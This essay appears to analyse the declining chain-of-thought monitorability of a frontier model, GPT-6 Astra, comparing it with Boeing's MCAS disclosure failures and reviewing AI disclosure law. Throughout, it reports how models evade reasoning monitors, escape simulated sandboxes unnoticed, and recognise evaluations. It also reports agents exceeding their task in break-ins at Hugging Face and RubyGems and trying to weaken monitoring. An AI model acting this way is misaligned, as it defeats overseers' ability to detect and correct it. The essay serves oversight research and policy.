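| Actions only | The task, the model's outputs, its use of tools and the results | Higher |
| Both | All of the above | Lower at most lengths of output |

Across these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than the monitor that saw only actions. But the advantage was smaller for Astra than for Sol, because the monitor with full access did worse and the actions-only monitor did better.

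Part of the improvement for the actions-only monitor is misleading. On SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them more clumsily. OpenAI notes that Astra "did not have lower obfuscation intent." On two other tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Other improvements were real. For example, in a test where a patient's opinion influenced the models' answers to health questions, Astra's answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

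OpenAI's tests also indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehavior is harder to recognize from actions alone. If a model does poor work on AI safety research, for example, its actions may look the same whether it is deliberately underperforming or lacks the skill.

### Less text and weaker evidence

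Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning than Sol and more often writing little or nothing before acting. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, most of the gap disappeared on SHADE-Arena, on impossible coding tasks that invite cheating, and on health questions with missing evidence.

Comparing reasoning of equal length is a fair way to judge how informative the text is, but it doesn't show what an overseer gets in practice. Users choose a model's reasoning effort, and at the same medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

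Empty reasoning can make a monitor less effective even when the remaining reasoning reveals as much as before. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehavior when there is reasoning to read and 20% when there is none. If 5% of a model's runs have no reasoning, the monitor catches 86.5% overall. If 30% have none, it catches 69%.

On a few tests, the text itself was less informative. Astra's reasoning remained harder to monitor at longer lengths in tests of destructive actions and in the test with the patient's opinion. In the latter, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them with reasons that appeared unrelated to the opinion. This resembles the bookkeeping agent's excuse about a courier fee.

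On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for a justification for what it is already inclined to do, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate disguise.

OpenAI says Astra seems to have less need to write out its reasoning and less inclination to do so. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues expected reasoning to be informative on these two grounds, necessity and propensity, so a decline in both is more serious than a change of style.

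### Control over the reasoning

CoT controllability rose sharply. OpenAI used the same kind of test as in its March study, but compared passages of similar length because long reasoning is harder to control. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

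UK AISI found the same pattern in its own tests, where Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. It also found that control still weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking both discussed possible answers anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The question tested recall, so Astra didn't need to work out the answer in writing. A model that can control its written reasoning and also answer without it can leave a monitor with nothing useful to read.

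When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it was generally much better at this than Sol.

In March, OpenAI called low controllability good news for monitoring, but six months later that assurance no longer held. OpenAI repeated its measurement and published the result on the day it released the new model, whereas Boeing had left the FAA's training specialists with an outdated description of MCAS.

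Astra's reasoning can be harder to read than Sol's, even when the text is available. UK AISI found that it is more compressed and has more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though a reader can generally follow it. Some early evidence suggested that the text becomes less readable later in a long task.

People outside OpenAI may have less information for overseeing Astra. UK AISI could not consistently get summaries of Astra's reasoning through the interface that customers use. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Without them, a customer who relied on summaries to supervise an agent would have only its actions and answers.

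### Half-hour problems without written steps

OpenAI can run Astra with its reasoning switched off, a setting it does not plan to offer to customers. Astra could complete many more tasks this way than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra could not instead work through the problem in its answer or with a tool.

UK AISI measures this no-CoT capability by estimating how long skilled competition students would take to solve various math problems. It then finds the student solving time at which a model gets half the problems right without writing any steps. In September, it put Astra at 30.9 minutes and Sol at 3.6. These figures are estimates of how long the students would take, not how long the models took.

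*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the institute's December findings, gives later figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than about 6 for earlier models. Both pairs of figures imply a roughly seven- to ninefold increase.

These estimates may be too high. UK AISI warned in September that the test problems or their solutions might have been in Astra's training data, in which case it could have recalled some answers instead of working them out. But half the September estimate would still be more than four times Sol's, and OpenAI's own tests with reasoning switched off also showed a large improvement.

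In practice, this means a model can do more without leaving a written trace. Astra could probably plan a more complicated fraud than Sol before it had to write out any steps. But UK AISI tested math, and nobody knows how closely the result carries over to planning fraud.

When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehavior that doesn't require a chain of thought.

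That conclusion is somewhat too comforting because, as Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged, the steps a model has to write down may not be the incriminating ones. An agent hiding $40,000 across a firm's accounts could list each month's totals, which would look like normal work, and decide where to put the false entries without writing that down, so a monitor would see the arithmetic but no stated intention to hide the money.

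### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Mills's Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Davies and Bearman write that, as of October, the company had not categorically confirmed the design.

In an ordinary Transformer, each token passes through every layer once. A looped Transformer sends the output of some layers back through those same layers before writing the next token. This adds steps of calculation without adding layers, and the extra steps don't appear as text.

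Suppose a model has 100 layers and a calculation needs 1,000 steps in sequence. Without a loop, the model must write at least 10 tokens to finish. If 40 of the layers run three times, each token gets 60 + (3 × 40) = 180 steps, and the model needs at least 6 tokens. If the same 40 layers run 25 times, each token gets 1,060 steps, so the model could finish the calculation without writing any intermediate result.

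A small loop is therefore much like adding layers, which developers have always done, but a large one could remove the main reason long reasoning passes through text. Redwood Research had warned about this possibility, which it called "opaque recurrence."

*万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, in which 华尔街见闻 introduces and translates an article by a machine learning author, includes a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would have at most 200 steps per token, close to the milder version in the example. Astra is therefore unlikely to do most of its reasoning in a loop. Pachocki's statement does not cover later models, and a developer that already uses a loop could increase the number of passes.

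*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) traces the technique back to 2018. Raschka doubts that it explains Astra's shorter reasoning, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol, a model in the same family, to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was hiding something.

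This is a good explanation for the length, but a weaker one for why Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's on some tests even when the passages were equally long, and for why Astra became so much better at following instructions about the text.

### The dispute over causes

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. It is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning, which would rule out a serious repeat of its earlier accidental grading. It is also "quite confident" that changes in the model's design do not explain the rise in controllability. Across models, controllability has risen together with capability without a chain of thought.

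OpenAI's statement about the design applies only to controllability. Recurrent depth would most directly increase the model's capability without a chain of thought, so the statement does not rule out that the loop had some effect on monitorability.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributed the decline to a combination of causes. Better initial training lets models do more without putting their reasoning into words. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. And they work in more complex settings, where reasoning blends with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between the outputs it trains and the reasoning it tries to leave alone.

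Pachocki's last point is close to what Redwood Research calls spillover, where training on a model's outputs changes its reasoning. A developer might be able to reduce this cause, whereas greater capability is the developer's goal.

Commentators outside OpenAI have argued that capability can't explain the whole decline. One reason is that no-CoT capability jumped far more than they would have expected from Astra's general improvement. Another is that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OpenAI's March study, whereas Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. Greater capability doesn't by itself explain why the same kind of training had the opposite effect on Astra.

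Critics also point out that monitorability held up well on some tests but fell most on those where candid reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions. That pattern might come from indirect training pressure, or from training text that describes how companies monitor their models. Haskins and colleagues had shown that documents about a monitor could change what a model wrote, though in an experiment designed to produce that effect.

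The controllability scores give some support to OpenAI's view that the decline was not specific to Astra. As odds, they rose from about 1:58 for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 1:5 for Sol and 3:2 for Astra, so the proportional increase from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol was at least as large as that from Sol to Astra. The reports of a loop concerned Astra, so unless Sol also had one, something else was already increasing models' control over their reasoning.

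In November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers published a broader study of what affects monitorability over a model's development. They tracked no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which they describe as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, rather than measuring it directly.

| What changed | Effect the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in the initial training | Higher no-CoT capability |
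| Some changes to the model's design | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase CoT controllability |

The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This supports OpenAI's account of Astra, but the results for design and model-generated data give the critics some support, because developers can make different choices about both.

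Researchers measure the prediction of text by perplexity, which is lower when a model is less surprised by what it reads. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, its perplexity is

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

If a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64, its square root is 1/8, and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

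Lower perplexity brings more no-CoT capability, probably in part because people often write down a result without the working. To predict the number that follows "the total comes to," a model has to do the sum within its layers.

In the December 5 forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the connection, argued that designs such as the reported loop can add to the effect, and asked other leading developers to publish the same comparison as OpenAI. If the connection holds, developers can't easily avoid it, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to make a model more capable.

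Capability seems to have caused much of Astra's decline, and training choices probably caused some of it. If capability caused nearly all of it, the next generation of models will be even harder to monitor, and no correction to one company's training will prevent that. OpenAI was still investigating the rise in controllability when it released Astra and hoped to reverse it in later training runs.

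### Fewer violations and less visibility

A model that is harder to monitor may still be safer if it misbehaves less. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. In tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorized transactions or destroying data. OpenAI regards this better behavior as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

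The lower number of flags is weaker evidence of better behavior than it appears, because a monitor can flag only what it detects. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, but the monitor had caught 40% of Astra's cases and 80% of Sol's, the flags would also have fallen by half. Part of the actual fall probably reflects better behavior, since Astra also did better in tests that judged its actions. But the decline in monitorability makes the size of the improvement harder to know.

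Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model is not necessarily reliable just because no failures have been observed. OpenAI cited Astra's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring as reasons for caution.

OpenAI responded to the decline partly by monitoring more, and it now runs monitors on all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. The company is also studying methods that don't depend on written reasoning, such as reading a model's internal activity. It is also studying training that would make reasoning more informative without rewarding concealment. Anwar and colleagues have tested one form of this training on much smaller models.

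OpenAI said it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The system card does not specify the limit. It acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether any of these efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve.

### A trend across developers

Astra's decline was unusually large, but other companies' models also became harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman collected the developers' own disclosures up to mid-October. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models," though it found the reasoning still legible and informative, with no spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

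These disclosures make it less likely that a single design choice at OpenAI explains the whole decline in monitorability. But they are hard to compare because each company uses its own nonstandard tests.

UK AISI is better placed to make comparisons because it tests models from several developers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on December 2, Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." The institute had forecast in May that these properties were likely to erode. The evidence comes mainly from pre-release model tests, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

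Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute explicitly instructed the models to leave the content out, and its findings do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

Another experiment is relevant to whether monitoring actions alone will be enough. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT.

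There are good reasons not to read the 45% as a forecast. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, and the figure excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused to try. If those rounds are included, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, monitors of actions do not stay equally effective when reasoning gets harder to read.

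Tests are becoming less reliable. In 96% of the rounds of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that behaves well when it expects to be observed might behave differently when it doesn't. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present, so awareness of monitoring can affect the reasoning available for review as well as the model's behavior.

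OpenAI's September results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version of the model. The company's November study gives no reason to expect an improvement, since a more capable model trained in a similar way could probably do even more without written reasoning. Only new measurements can show whether OpenAI has reversed the rise in controllability.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. For example, when OpenAI's agents tried to weaken monitoring of work inside the company, their reasoning remained transparent. But the institute's researchers saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself, and they expect monitors may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehavior in future, whether they read the reasoning or only the record of actions.

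## Disclosure duties for flight software and for AI reasoning

Boeing had information about MCAS that the pilots flying the 737 MAX lacked. Similarly, an AI developer often has a model's raw reasoning, while the people using the model get a summary.

### Who can read the raw reasoning

OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning from users since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning in February 2025, then switched to summaries with its Claude 4 models that May. Google had also shown users Gemini's raw reasoning, and it switched to summaries the same month.

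Davies and Bearman accept two reasons for withholding the reasoning text. Other developers could train models on it to copy abilities that were expensive to create. The reasoning also sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may already have gone through the steps in its reasoning.

Both reasons are much stronger against publishing the text than against showing it to a few vetted experts. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access for "qualified third parties," such as governments, accredited researchers and outside evaluators working inside the company. Several developers already gave METR such access in early 2026, sharing raw reasoning from their internal models for a risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning for a specific safety purpose. Anthropic has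 said it would generally try to tell evaluators about a model's design if this was highly relevant to a risk, though it worries about leaks.

A customer running an AI agent is in the position most like the pilots'. A firm that lets an agent handle its accounts has to answer for the result, but it can't read the agent's original reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra, it may not even get all the summaries. But the firm knows what it isn't seeing, so it can check the agent's actions more carefully or choose another product. The Lion Air pilots hadn't been told about MCAS, so they had no reason to take precautions against it.

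People who never chose to use the agent have even less information. During the July break-in, Hugging Face could find traces of OpenAI's agents on its servers but could not read their reasoning about what to do next.

### What changed for flight software

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates something needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed. They must explain the system's design, what it is for and how it can fail.

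This definition depends on what a system does, so a manufacturer can't avoid the duty by choosing a different name. Describing MCAS as an addition to speed trim would make no difference under the new law.

Several other provisions correspond closely to what went wrong.

| What happened with MCAS | What the 2020 law requires |
|---|---|
| The manuals left it out | The FAA must ensure that manuals describe such systems and tell crews how to respond if they fail |
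| The FAA's training specialists relied on a description that the redesign had made outdated | The manufacturer must report changes that would materially alter what it has told the FAA |
| Boeing's internal documents recorded that a slow response could be catastrophic | The manufacturer must disclose failures that it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic |
| The MAX needed software to meet the rules on handling | The manufacturer must disclose handling that would break the rules without software |

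A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, much less than the $243.6 million Boeing expected simulator training to cost. The FAA's power to refuse certification is probably a stronger incentive. The law also requires the FAA to revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

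The FAA had already allowed the MAX to fly again a month earlier, after a grounding of 20 months. Its airworthiness directive and training report of November 2020 required changes to the software, the displays, the manuals and the training:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilot can always hold the nose up with the control column.
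- The "AOA disagree" alert works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the optional dial.
- The flight manual has new or revised procedures for eight kinds of fault, including a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and disagreeing sensors.
- Pilots must complete ground training and a session in a full-flight simulator before they fly the MAX. They practice trimming with the hand wheel after a runaway stabilizer, and they deal with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading during takeoff.

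Boeing had spent years trying to avoid simulator training, but recommended it in January 2020. The takeoff exercise also covers the alarms that a faulty sensor would trigger, which Boeing's original tests had left out.

The FAA required changes to the flight software as well as disclosure in the manual. An accurate manual entry would have helped the Lion Air crew, but a pilot who has read about a dangerous system still has to react correctly within seconds. The new software does more than the new manual to prevent another crash, because a single faulty sensor can no longer activate MCAS.

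### Five conditions and five indicators

An AI developer can't write a complete manual entry for a model whose behavior nobody specified in advance. But it can tell overseers how far they can trust the model's written reasoning, much as an aircraft manufacturer should tell pilots in the manual whether an alert works. Davies and Bearman divide this kind of trust into five conditions and propose one indicator for each. They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026.

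| Condition for useful monitoring | What the developer should disclose | Current disclosure at all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs the text for complex work | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the text | Average rating of how easy it is to follow, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The text reflects the computation behind the answer | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
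| The monitor catches harmful behavior | Share of harmful behavior that gets past the monitor | Partial |
| The reasoning adds to what actions already show | The monitor's performance with reasoning only, actions only and both | Full |

The order matters because each condition depends on the ones before it. If a model stops reasoning in text, for example, nobody can rate the text's readability or test its faithfulness. When several indicators get worse together, the earliest one on the list shows where monitoring first failed.

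AI reasoning can be hard to read even when the developer publishes it. In an October 2026 report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

A chain of thought can mislead in different ways, so checking its faithfulness takes several tests. Besides hint tests and tests that insert errors into the reasoning, Davies and Bearman suggest rewording the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording contained information that an ordinary reader would have missed.

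Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for qualities such as how informative each one was and whether outsiders could verify it. Optimization pressure on the reasoning scored highest for informativeness and lowest for verifiability, so they left it out. The chosen indicators could therefore show that a model's reasoning had become less useful, but not that training had caused it. They would reflect the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic only if it had done enough damage to change one of them.

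They also chose not to use reports of real incidents in which a model got past its monitor, although these scored only one point less than the detection rate they selected. Davies and Bearman note that aviation already has incident reporting of this kind but expect AI developers to resist it. Such reporting may be worth insisting on, because the Hugging Face logs showed outsiders things about agents' motives that no test score had.

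The scores are the researchers' own judgments. They consulted about ten specialists but did not have several people score the candidates independently, and they describe the exact rankings as only indicative.

The audit's main finding is that no company reports all five indicators in full. Davies and Bearman still consider full reporting feasible because, for each indicator, at least one company has reported something. But only uplift, the improvement that comes from reading the reasoning, earned any company a full mark, so nobody has yet shown that a company can report the other four in full. Partial marks often meant that a company had tested only one kind of task or given summaries instead of raw data.

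### Checking a developer's own score

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests without the raw reasoning. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches 90% of misbehavior when it reads the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it reads only the actions. An outside team with ordinary customer access could check the 60%. If the team's own monitor caught 75% when it also read the reasoning summaries, the team could not tell whether the summaries had left out important evidence or the developer's 90% was too high.

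The developers also rely largely on private tests and settings. Even an honestly reported score depends on which misbehavior the company tested, how capable the monitor was and how many false alarms the company accepted. Two companies could both report an uplift of 30 percentage points even if one company's model were harder to monitor.

The monitor in the published test may also differ from the one the company runs every day. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important differences. They point out that outside testers have found gaps in monitoring, but they don't try to measure whether a company's monitors cover all the activity they should. Even perfect scores would therefore not have revealed that OpenAI was running no monitors on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

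Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with more access, either through evaluators working inside the companies or through an independent verification organization. Like the FAA, these evaluators would depend on information from the companies they assess. Accurate facts about MCAS got lost inside the FAA, so outside evaluators will need enough time and staff to connect the information they receive, as well as the right to receive it.

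### Current law on AI reasoning

Some rules in the EU's AI Act and in the laws of California and New York come close to requiring a developer to keep a model's reasoning monitorable or publish a monitorability score, but none of these laws expressly requires either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a disclosure duty for AI reasoning. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Under its safety chapter, companies with the most capable models should give independent evaluators access to a model's chains of thought, if it has them, as part of monitoring after release. A company is exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The code lists techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought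 reasoning" only as an example of a possible safety measure. A company could follow the code and still release a model whose reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's.

The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to make the systems log events automatically. Organizations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. According to ComplexDiscovery, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. Even when they apply, the duties don't require the logs to contain any reasoning.

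The Act's rules on reporting incidents have gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organization LawAI, argues that the rules might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The only relevant category was serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. LawAI also describes how the European Commission has tried to work around this problem for cybersecurity.

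California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that based its safety case on readable reasoning would therefore have to be careful about its claims. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the law doesn't require them to preserve the reasoning that might reveal the deception.

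New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. LaRoche (2026) explains in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that a newer Illinois law adds annual independent audits. LaRoche mainly criticizes the three states for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. These laws therefore don't stop a developer from deleting the reasoning logs an investigator would need. Aviation rules, by contrast, require airliners to carry flight recorders and airlines to preserve the data after an accident.

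All these laws determine which developers they cover partly by the amount of computation used in training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds don't count computation during use, although a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer. Ansari therefore includes the monitorability of reasoning among 20 possible tools for governing models in use. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a technically advanced government running a model and trying to evade the rules.

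Congress has several proposals to consider. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. In July they introduced part of the draft separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

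*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Later that month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a proposal for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure by certain companies. Another federal proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict or shut down a system that concealed its behavior from monitors. After such an order, the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records. That would help investigators, but the government could act only after somebody noticed the concealment.

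Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. An audit or transparency report could cover monitorability without new wording if auditors or regulators asked for it, but for now disclosure is largely up to the companies.

### The case for a legal duty

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not give up scrutiny for greater capability. They cite that year's break-ins, including a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers discovered. If outsiders have to find such incidents themselves, developers are evidently not disclosing all of them voluntarily.

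The law often treats a deliberate act differently from an accident. If an employee hides $40,000 across a firm's accounts, investigators can look for emails that show the employee meant to do it. An AI agent may leave no evidence of intent except its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning showed that agents knew they were going beyond their task, which their commands alone would not have proved. Investigators still need to check the reasoning, because a model's account of its own beliefs can be wrong.

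O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws. Readable reasoning would make such a design easier to check, because an agent that respects the law and one that obeys it only because it expects to be caught otherwise can behave identically in a test.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring to become more important for public safety and national security as people use AI where more is at stake. A customer can choose to accept a poorly monitored agent, but a hospital or power company attacked by that agent had no say in the choice, which is a good reason not to leave it entirely to developers and their customers.

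A disclosure duty could also help developers that want to keep reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman think most leading companies value monitorability, but each may hesitate to give anything up for it unless it knows its competitors will too. Voluntary reporting can put the more open company at a disadvantage, because a company that never runs the tests has no bad results to explain. After OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a risk assessment.

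The same episode shows the limits of reporting. OpenAI knew about the decline, published it and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability, and that a developer could report falling scores without acting on them.

### Cost, gaming and lost capability

Reporting would take fairly little extra work, since the leading developers already publish long system cards and run many of the tests. Running full faithfulness tests before and after training would take more work, as would giving outsiders secure access. Monitoring people's use of AI also raises privacy problems, which Ansari considers more serious than those raised by monitoring training.

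The MAX case suggests that acting on a disclosure costs more than making it. Adding a procedure to the manuals after the Lion Air crash cost little, whereas simulator training was expensive. An AI developer could likewise publish a poor monitorability score at little cost, but improving the score might require using a smaller model that reasons for longer or giving up a more efficient design.

That gives companies a reason to make their scores look good. Davies and Bearman try to limit gaming by specifying what developers should report without prescribing the tests. They also expect that using several indicators will reveal when a company improves one score and neglects the others. But a company that chooses its own tests can choose flattering ones, and different tests make companies hard to compare. Outside evaluators with raw access could reduce both problems by running the same tests on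 every company's models and keeping some questions secret.

The objection about lost capability applies mainly to a duty to preserve monitorability. Designs that reason internally could be faster and more capable. Better models also tend to need less written reasoning. If that continues, a law that forbade any fall in monitorability would in effect limit how capable models could become. Some people would welcome such a limit, but lawmakers should debate it openly instead of introducing it through a rule about readable text.

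The case for a duty to disclose is therefore much stronger than the case for a fixed minimum score. A proposal from Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, summarized by Davies and Bearman, falls between the two. It would require a developer that moved away from written reasoning to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. It would help to measure the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps and have outsiders verify the figure, as Redwood Research has proposed.

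Aviation law works in a similar way. It allows software to move the controls without a pilot's command, but requires the manufacturer to explain the software and satisfy the FAA that the aircraft is safe. For AI, it is hard to know what evidence should satisfy a regulator. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that methods for examining a model's internal activity could not yet replace its written reasoning.
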